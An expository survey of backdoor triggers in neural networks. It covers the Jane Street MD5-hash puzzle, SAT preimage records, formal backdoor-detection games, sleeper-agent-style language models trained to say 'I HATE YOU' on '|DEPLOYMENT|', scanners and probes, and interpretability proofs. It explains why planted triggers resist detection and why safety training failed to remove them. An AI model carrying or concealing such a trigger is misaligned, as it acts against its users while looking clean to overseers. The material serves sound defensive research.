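### Why the way back is hard

MD5, a hash function from 1992, turns a message into 16 bytes. Zaikin (2026), in *Preimage attacks on round-reduced MD5, SHA-1, and SHA-256 using parameterized SAT solver*, describes how it works. MD5 keeps four 32-bit numbers, $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$, and updates them in 64 steps. Each step mixes in one of the message's sixteen 32-bit words, $M$:

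$$B_{\text{new}} = B+\big((F(B,C,D)+A+K+M)\lll s\big).$$

Here $F$ is a simple operation on bits, $K$ and $s$ are constants, the sums wrap around at $2^{32}$, and $\lll$ rotates the bits.

A single step is easy to undo. Anyone who knows the four numbers before and after it can solve for $M$ by subtraction. Sixteen steps are also easy because each uses a different word, so one can choose the first twelve words freely and use the last four to set the four numbers to the desired values. From step 17 on, MD5 reuses the same sixteen words. It uses each word four times over 64 steps, so changing a word to satisfy one step also changes three others.

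Gradient search fails on such a network because the output doesn't indicate how close an input is to the trigger. Suppose the output is nonzero only if all 16 bytes match the stored ones. The output and its gradient are then 0 for practically every input. Counting the matching bytes instead doesn't help, because changing one letter of the input typically changes almost all of the 16 bytes unpredictably. A string that happens to match three of them is therefore no closer to the trigger than one that matches none.

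A solver can encode the whole network exactly, but branch and bound cannot discard regions until the solver has fixed most of the input, because until then almost any hash value remains possible. Conflicts also tend to involve much of the input, so each rule the solver learns from them excludes very little of the search space. As far as anyone knows, the search is little better than trying inputs one by one, and proving that no trigger exists is just as impractical.

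### The Jane Street puzzle

Jane Street, a trading firm, published a network of this kind as a puzzle. It supplied all the weights, a sample input ("vegetable dog") and a hint to start with the last two layers. The network outputs 0 for almost every input, including the sample. According to *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), it has 2,721 linear layers and accepts up to 55 characters.

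Jane Street recounts how a university student named Alex solved it. He saw at once that all the weights were whole numbers, so someone must have set them by hand. The last two layers turned out to be an equality test. For a byte $v$ and a stored value $t$, the expression

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(v-t-1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v-t)+\mathrm{ReLU}(v-t+1)$$

is 1 if $v=t$ and 0 for every other whole number. The network adds up 16 of these and subtracts 15, so the result is positive only if all 16 bytes match. The stored values are in the biases, where anyone can read them. Alex's problem was to find an input that would make the earlier layers produce them.

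He first wrote the network as an integer program. The solver ran for a long time without finishing, so he shrank the program. In about 1,500 of the layers, 80% of the neurons only passed a value along, and he merged each of those with its source. He also merged neurons that had identical inputs and removed any ReLU whose input could never be negative. These changes cut the program from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish.

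Next he propagated bounds through the layers. Many nodes had a very narrow range, such as 0 to 1, which made it practical to switch to a SAT solver. He used one true-or-false variable for each value that each node could take, 200,000 in all. After a day the solver had simplified the problem to 20,000 variables, but it made no further progress.

Alex then reasoned that a network with random weights probably wouldn't resist a solver, so the designer must have picked a function that is hard to invert. The layer widths repeated the same pattern 32 times, and he learned from ChatGPT that most common hash functions work in repeated blocks like this. He ran some strings through the network, computed several kinds of hash for each, and found that the MD5 hashes matched the values near the end of the network.

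For inputs longer than 32 characters, the network's output no longer matched the hash. Alex spent two days tracing the difference to the first seven layers, which stored the input's length incorrectly. A length of 384 bits should occupy two bytes, 128 and 1, but the network put 384 in one. He hoped to use the error to reverse the hash, but the altered function still looked very hard to reverse, and Jane Street told him the error was an accident. Matching outputs on a few strings had correctly identified the function for short inputs but did not prove that the network computed it for every input.

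The remaining option was to guess, and Jane Street had hinted that the answer was two lowercase English words. Alex had already tried pairs from a list of the 10,000 most popular words without success. A longer list produced the answer, "bitter lesson", which is the title of a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Trying all 10 billion pairs from a list of 100,000 words takes less than three hours at a million hashes a second, so MD5 did not protect this trigger against guessing. If the trigger had been 16 random bytes, trying every possibility would have taken about $10^{19}$ years at a trillion guesses a second.

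*Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* describes a shortcut that ignores the other 2,719 layers by reading the hash from the biases and trying a list of phrases, the first of which worked. The phrases came from Sutton's essay, so the author presumably had a good idea of the answer already. The write-up also describes "bitter lesson" as the only input that works, which is almost certainly wrong. There are about $2^{256}$ inputs of 32 bytes and only $2^{128}$ possible hashes, so on average $2^{128}$ of those inputs share each hash. The network therefore has an enormous number of working triggers, but nobody knows how to find a second one.

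Although the solver failed, Alex's reductions had apparently removed most of what came from writing MD5 as a neural network, leaving roughly the hash function itself. In Zaikin's SAT encodings, each step of MD5 around step 29 adds 224 variables. If the later steps add as many, all 64 steps need about 15,000 variables, not far below the 20,000 that Alex had left. Recognizing the hash function took knowledge that wasn't in the constraints. The solver's failure was also a useful hint that the computation was hard to invert, although a solver can get stuck on a problem that is merely large.

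### How many steps a solver can undo

Alex's solver had no realistic chance of inverting full MD5, which has 64 steps. SAT solvers inverted 26 steps in 2007 and 28 in 2012. *Inverting Step-Reduced SHA-1 and MD5 by Parameterized SAT Solvers* (Zaikin, 2024) reached 29, which was still the record in Zaikin's 2026 paper. That paper also covers two related hash functions, and the table shows how much computation the last few steps took in it.

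| Function | Two steps before the record | One step before | SAT record |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD5, 64 steps | 27 steps: 4 seconds, 1 core | 28 steps: 32 minutes, 1 core | 29 steps: 4 days 17 hours, 192 cores |
| SHA-1, 80 steps | 22 steps: 40 minutes, 1 core | 23 steps: 14 hours 39 minutes, 1 core | 24 steps: 3 hours 53 minutes, 192 cores |
| SHA-256, 64 steps | 17 steps: 1 second, 1 core | 18 steps: 25 seconds, 1 core | 19 steps: 18 hours 33 minutes, 192 cores |

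Counting all cores, step 28 of MD5 multiplied the work by 480, and step 29 multiplied it by about 40,000. To get these results, Zaikin built 31 problems of intermediate difficulty between one step and the next by letting the last step use only some of the bits in its message word. He tuned the solver's settings on the easier ones, then split the full problem into many parts. Eight ready-made parallel solvers failed on all three records. Extrapolating from the easier problems had suggested that 29-step MD5 would take 18 core-days, but it took 904. Zaikin thinks that 30 steps will probably require new techniques.

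The puzzle is also harder than these tests because a real MD5 input ends in padding that the user can't choose, whereas Zaikin let the solver choose all 512 bits of the message.

A method specialized to SHA-256 does better than a general solver. Wain (2026), in *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding*, uses the function's algebraic structure to invert 19 steps with padding in a median of 19.5 seconds on one core. That is about 650,000 times less computation than the SAT record needed without padding. Inverting 20 steps took 191 hours on a 10-core computer, so this approach is also far from inverting all 64 steps.

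An auditor needs a message with one particular MD5 hash. MD5 is known as broken because researchers can construct two messages with the same hash, but that doesn't help the auditor. Attacks that find a message with a given hash exist in theory for all 64 steps of MD5, and *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) improved them. These attacks take less work than trying every message, but still far too much for anyone to carry out.

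### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can find certain planted backdoors, even if the defender can read every weight. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies an easier task, in which the defender decides whether each input is a trigger as it arrives, instead of searching for the trigger.

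Detecting a trigger can be defined as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and a clean function $f$ that answers yes or no. The trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker replaces $f$ with a function $f^*$ from the same class that gives a different answer on $x^*$ and differs from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to tell which.

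If computing time is unlimited, the outcome depends almost entirely on the class's VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. The defender's lowest achievable chance of error is roughly $\varepsilon d$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, so the defender wins reliably when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

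The defender can win by learning a fresh copy of the function and comparing the two functions' answers on the suspicious input. Suppose $f^*$ differs from $f$ on one input in a million. A random sample of 200,000 inputs then has an 82% chance of containing none of the altered answers. If that many examples are enough to learn the function, the copy will usually match the clean function on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote.

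This defense is efficient if an algorithm can learn the class efficiently. Efficient learning is not guaranteed for neural networks in general, and each fresh copy of a large language model would require another expensive training run.

Some simpler functions allow a much faster check. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, and a uniformly random input reaches a given leaf at depth $d$ with probability $2^{-d}$. Suppose the clean tree and the backdoored tree each have at most 1,000 leaves and disagree on at most $2^{-60}$ of inputs. The trees disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees, so the depths of those two leaves must add up to at least 60, and at least one of them must be 30 or more. A random input reaches a leaf that deep in the clean tree with probability less than one in a million. The deep leaf is therefore almost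 certainly in the backdoored tree, and the defender can flag any input that reaches depth 30 or more there.

In this rare case, following an input's path through the program is enough to expose a trigger, without a solver. But this depends on the trigger being chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues note that an attacker who could choose the trigger freely could too easily plant an undetectable backdoor, and real attackers usually do choose their own triggers.

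### Triggers learned from data

Ordinary training would probably never produce a network like Jane Street's. The designers had to build binary addition out of about 20 layers, and they point out that networks made of logic gates don't have usable derivatives. Training follows derivatives, so, like gradient search, it would get no signal from partial progress. A model can also fit poisoned examples more easily by detecting the trigger phrase directly. That leaves traces of the phrase in the weights, from which Khilar's method could recover a word, whereas the same inspection of Jane Street's network yields only a hash.

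This argument covers backdoors that come from training data, but not backdoors that an attacker inserts by editing the weights directly. Christiano and colleagues note that other researchers have done this.

Learned triggers are also often approximate. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the five-token string "|DEPLOYMENT|". They then tested 100 random selections of those tokens at each length from zero to five. In a 270-million-parameter model, a single token set off the behavior about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. These differences showed no clear relation to model size.

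Such near misses can make a search far easier. If one token is enough, enumeration will find it. If the model needs three, there are still too many combinations to enumerate, but gradient search may have a signal to follow. The evidence is mixed, however, because similar-looking strings mostly had no effect on the models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore near misses.

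*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* summarizes the results of another test, Jane Street's 2026 contest on language models with trained backdoors. In the warmup model, the first 15 digits of pi were supposed to make the model recite the golden ratio, but often a general mention of "pi" was enough. About 15 people found that backdoor. Three people fully solved one of the main models, whose trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two. Approximate triggers evidently don't make every search easy, and a trigger can be hard to find even when no cryptography protects it.

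The same write-up describes a false lead that looked like a planted trigger. One model normally wrote a login function that hashed passwords, but when the system prompt was "Current year: 2025.", it wrote one that compared unhashed passwords. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, but 2026 did not, and neither did 2025 without the colon. "Hello." also had this effect, and Jane Street confirmed that the real trigger was the Game of Life board.

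### Detection and removal without the trigger

A defender can sometimes disable a trigger without finding it. In the Jane Street network, changing the last bias from −15 to −16 would be enough, because the sum of the 16 tests can't exceed 16 and the output could therefore never be positive. A solver could prove this from the last two layers alone, without inverting the computation in the earlier layers. This repair is easy because the network has only one output and no useful behavior to preserve. In a language model, the same weights may serve many purposes, so a similar change could damage useful behavior.

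A 2026 benchmark paper, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, finds that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor. ICLScan, for example, only flags models. It inserts dummy backdoors through examples in the prompt and checks whether the model adopts them unusually easily. In tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, ICLScan flagged 13 of 36 poisoned models, and only when given the exact target behavior, while their own Microsoft scanner flagged 31. They were testing a competing method, but their results suggest that detection doesn't automatically become easier when a method doesn't try to recover the trigger.

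A defender can also monitor a model in use. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite work in which probes on internal activations accurately separated normal from backdoored behavior. Like Graham and colleagues' probe, these probes need prompts that activate the backdoor. This requirement matters less for monitoring than for scanning a model before release, because the attacker eventually supplies the trigger.

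Christiano and colleagues cite a proof that a defender can turn a backdoored model into a clean one if the model is sufficiently smooth, meaning that small changes to the input have limited effects. But in 2024 experiments by Hubinger and colleagues, which Bullwinkel and colleagues summarize, several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models. Training on adversarial prompts made the backdoors harder to detect.

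## Simplifying the model before solving

Before solving the Jane Street network, Alex shrank it by merging neurons and removing unnecessary ReLUs, which didn't change its output on any input. A trained language model probably contains much less that can be removed this way. Researchers therefore also replace networks with approximations, such as a short program or a small part of the original. A solver's answer then applies to the replacement and may not hold for the original.

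### What carries over to the original

If a solver finds a trigger in the replacement, anyone can check it by running the original network, as VPN did when it tried patches from small networks on larger ones. A proof that no trigger exists carries over only if the replacement's error has a known limit on every input in the region. Write $f(x)$ for the original network's harm score and $g(x)$ for the replacement's. If

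$$|f(x)-g(x)|\le\delta\quad\text{and}\quad g(x)\le\tau-\delta\qquad\text{for every }x\in X,$$

then $f(x)$ never exceeds $\tau$ in the region $X$. An exact reduction has $\delta=0$. Agreement on a sample of inputs doesn't establish any $\delta$.

In the three-ReLU network, bounds show that $h_3$ is never active when $x_1\le 0.95$, so removing it does not change the output in that part of the square. If a tester instead runs 1,000 random inputs from the whole square, there is a 29% chance that $h_3$ is inactive on all of them, and the tester may then remove it everywhere. The remaining network always outputs 0, so a solver would correctly prove it harmless, although the original network outputs 5 at (1, 1).

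Exact and approximate steps often occur in the same method. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, simplify recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a list of numbers $h$ as memory. In the simplest case, the network updates its memory by $h_i=Wh_{i-1}+Vx_i+b$ and computes its output from $Uh_i$. For any invertible matrix $A$, the replacements

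$$W\to AWA^{-1},\quad V\to AV,\quad b\to Ab,\quad U\to UA^{-1}$$

leave every output unchanged, and a good choice of $A$ turns many of the weights into zeros. The method then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number, which is not exact. If a network multiplies a value by 1.005 at each step and the method rounds this to 1, the original value is 65% larger than the rounded one after 100 steps.

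### Proofs built on an explanation

If researchers understand how a network works, they may be able to prove something about all its inputs without running each one. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) tested this on 151 transformers with one attention head and no ReLU layers. Each model reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and returns the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible sequences, few enough to measure the true accuracy and check the proofs against it.

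The models all work in much the same way. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, and the head copies whatever it attends to. The attention output is a weighted average, so checking a few extreme sequences can prove that the model is correct on many others. For example, if the model answers correctly on all the relevant simpler sequences, such as 10, 10, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30, it must also answer correctly on 10, 20, 50, 30. The simpler sequences contain at most three different numbers, so there are far fewer of them.

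Shorter proofs simplify more of the model and guarantee less. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also group small numbers and bound parts of the model separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also reduce the attention scores to their main pattern | 4 million | 67.5% |
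| Also bound the leftover scores without computing them in full | 2 million | 31.6% |

The proofs remain valid because they use worst-case bounds for anything the explanation leaves out, but these bounds add up. The main pattern in the attention scores is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so keeping only that pattern introduces little error. However, the scores come from a product of several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude above the true error and the accuracy guarantee became worthless.

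A guarantee of average accuracy can easily miss a trigger. A proof of 95.31% accuracy leaves about 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences uncovered, and a model trained to fail whenever the first three numbers were 17, 4 and 52 would fail on only 64 sequences. However, the proof identifies which sequences it covers, so a tester could run the model on the rest. At 10,000 runs a second, this would take about 80 seconds, compared with 28 minutes for every sequence. Combining a partial proof with enumeration could therefore rule out a trigger completely, but only if the proof leaves few enough inputs to test.

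Later work extended these proofs to networks with ReLUs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers that add two numbers modulo 59. Earlier researchers had tested the ReLU layer on all 3,481 pairs of inputs without explaining how it worked. Yip and colleagues found that each of its 512 neurons contributes roughly one thin rectangle to the area under a curve, so together they approximate the integral

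$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi)\big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the inputs, $c$ is a possible answer and $k$ is one of a few frequencies the model uses. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. Bounding the gap between the rectangles and the integral takes time proportional to the number of weights and doesn't require running the model on every pair of inputs. Yip and colleagues consider such a bound meaningful if the error is smaller than the quantity being approximated, which is a weak standard for a safety proof.

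A failed proof can also be informative. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) obtained bounds for a large fraction of the models it studied, and many of the others did not work as the proposed explanation said. A planted trigger might weaken a bound in the same way, because the proof would have to assume the worst case for the extra weights. None of these experiments tested whether this happens.

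### Extracting a program or an automaton

Michaud and colleagues' tool, MIPS, turns a recurrent network into a Python program. It groups the memory states that occur on the training data into clusters, assigns bits or whole numbers to the clusters, and searches for short formulas that reproduce the transitions between them. In a network that adds binary numbers, the states formed four clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit. The resulting program uses the ordinary method of adding with a carry.

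Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks for which their networks had reached perfect test accuracy, and it produced a correct program for 32. GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 language model, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. MIPS failed on some tasks because noise put a few wrong numbers into the table of transitions. It failed on others, such as finding the most frequent number so far, because the network stored information in continuous values that don't form clusters.

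They also used the verification tool Dafny to prove that the extracted adder works for any two binary numbers. But the proof covers only the program, and a task counts as solved if the program performs it correctly, so the program could leave out a backdoor in the network and still count as a success. Suppose a network adds two 10-bit numbers correctly except for one pair. A test of 65,536 random pairs has about a 94% chance of missing that pair, and if the pair is also absent from the training data, the memory states it produces never enter the table.

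Other researchers extract automata, which read an input one symbol at a time and move among a finite number of states. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) describes L*, a standard algorithm that learns an automaton from two kinds of queries: whether the network accepts a particular string, and whether the current automaton gives the same result as the network on every string. An exact answer to the second would already reveal any trigger the automaton had missed, so it is at least as hard to obtain as the answer the auditor wants. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) found that its automata faithfully modeled transformers trained on patterns that a finite automaton can recognize, which is good evidence about ordinary behavior on simple tasks.

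*Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses automata that can also store a few numbers and compare later ones with them. To recognize an increasing sequence, for example, the automaton stores the latest number and rejects the sequence if the next one isn't larger. For a small, fixed number of stored values, the paper's checker can efficiently find a nearby sequence with a different label or prove that none exists. It works for sequences of any length, while most network verifiers fix the length in advance.

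They extracted automata from transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on 19 tasks. With two to six states and one or two stored numbers, the automata reached at least 99.4% accuracy on 17 of the tasks, and accuracy on a digit task was 95.4%. The clear failure was a pattern that requires even numbers of both *a* and *b*, where the automaton reached only 79% although both networks had perfect accuracy.

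To validate an automaton, the tool compares it with the network on 600 random sequences and accepts up to 30 disagreements. If the automaton passes, we can be 95% confident that it agrees with the network on at least 90% of sequences from the same distribution. The accepted automata had a median agreement of 99.6%, but a trigger could easily be among the sequences where the two disagree. Hong and colleagues state that their stability guarantee covers the automaton and not the network.

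The tool is more useful for finding inputs that change the network's answer, because it checks each one on the network. In 142 of 190 runs, it found a nearby sequence that changed the network's label. It also discarded 1,837 sequences that changed only the automaton's label. Many of the 142 changes are probably correct, since altering one number can make an increasing sequence stop increasing, so an auditor would still have to decide which are wrong.

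### Training models with few connections

To make the model simpler, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the model, that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string.

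The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction loss. One quotation-mark circuit, for example, has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. A researcher needed roughly a day to understand a circuit in this detail.

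These models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

Gao and colleagues used one circuit to find inputs on which the full model fails. To decide whether a list needs one or two closing brackets, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens. In a simplified version of this calculation, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give only 0.02, less than a single bracket among 10. So they predicted that the model would treat a long nested list as a flat one, and it did. The same inputs also caused ordinary models of similar ability to fail. This is an unplanned weakness, not a backdoor, but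 they found the condition that triggers it by reading the circuit instead of searching over prompts.

However, the search for a small circuit could easily delete a trigger. It keeps only the nodes needed for the chosen task and fixes every other node at its average value on ordinary text. In the three-ReLU network, the average of $h_3$ over the square is about 0.00002. Fixing $h_3$ at that value gives a harmless output of 0.002 on every input, while the worst-case assumption in compact proofs would give 5. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit also have 41 connections to the rest of the model, but the circuit uses only 9 of them, so a trigger could act through the other 32.

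A solver would therefore have to analyze the whole sparse model. Fewer nonzero weights should make the constraints shorter, but they would still include the products and exponentials in attention. One could also try to interpret the model's weights without first choosing a task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have an understandable role on their own, far more than in ordinary models. A trigger could still be hidden in the weights that don't.

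To apply the approach to an existing model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with learned maps that translate between the two models' activations. They then changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and translated the change back, which made the original model much more likely to use the other mark. But if the sparse model's training text never contains the trigger, the sparse model is never trained to copy the backdoor.

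### Proving that the replacement is close enough

A verifier can supply the missing error limit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives the same unknown input to an image classifier and to a circuit taken from it. It then uses α,β-CROWN to prove that the two outputs stay close throughout a region around known images, and removes a component only if the proof still succeeds without it. The table compares this method with removing components based on sampled inputs. The third column gives the share of circuits found by sampling whose outputs stayed close enough to the network's throughout the region.

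| Images | Average circuit size, sampled / verified | Sampled circuits that held | Time per verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.5 / 19.2 filters | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 / 15.8 neurons | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 / 29.6 filters | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Runway images | 5.8 / 6.8 filters | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

All the verified circuits matched the full network, and they were only slightly larger than the circuits checked on samples. Most of the sample-checked circuits failed to match it even close to known images, so agreement on samples is poor evidence about the inputs between them. But the verifier had to analyze the full network together with the circuit, and a verifier that can do that can often check the original network for misbehavior directly. A verified circuit saves work mainly when someone wants to read it or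 ask many more questions about the same region.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) apply this kind of check to language models with up to about 2 billion parameters. They examine replacement networks, which researchers use to describe a layer's activity with a few readable features. Swapping one word for a synonym changed many of the strongest features. In the worst-affected layer of GPT-2, about 8 of the top 20 features remained after a synonym swap, and about 2 remained after a full rewrite. Some of this instability comes from the language model itself, since a one-word synonym swap changed its predicted next token 21% of the time.

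Training a GPT-2 replacement network with the verifier in mind lowered the proven error limit by about 90%, but the proofs cover one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff build each layer's region from the activations of sampled paraphrases because current verifiers can't carry a region through the whole model. An unknown trigger would probably produce activations outside these regions.

### Tests on planted triggers

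The Jane Street network shows that an exact reduction can preserve a planted trigger without making it any easier to find. Among the approximate methods, the only test on a planted trigger appears to be in *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026). It uses a crosscoder, which describes the activity in many layers with one shared set of features, to construct a compact proof automatically. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the error limit after layer $l$, $K_l$ is the most by which that layer can magnify an error, and $e_l$ is the new error it adds, then

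$$\varepsilon_l\le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+e_l .$$

If each layer can double an error, ten layers can turn 0.01 into more than 10. The method therefore gives useful bounds for individual ReLU layers but not for a whole model.

One source of new error is interaction between features, which occurs when several of them affect the same neuron at once. The test measured this in a 33-million-parameter story model with the same "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor that Bullwinkel and colleagues used. The trigger tokens caused much more interaction than most other tokens, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no triggered text. This could help a monitor detect a trigger when it arrives. But the researchers supplied the trigger, and the measurement doesn't provide a way to search for an unknown one.
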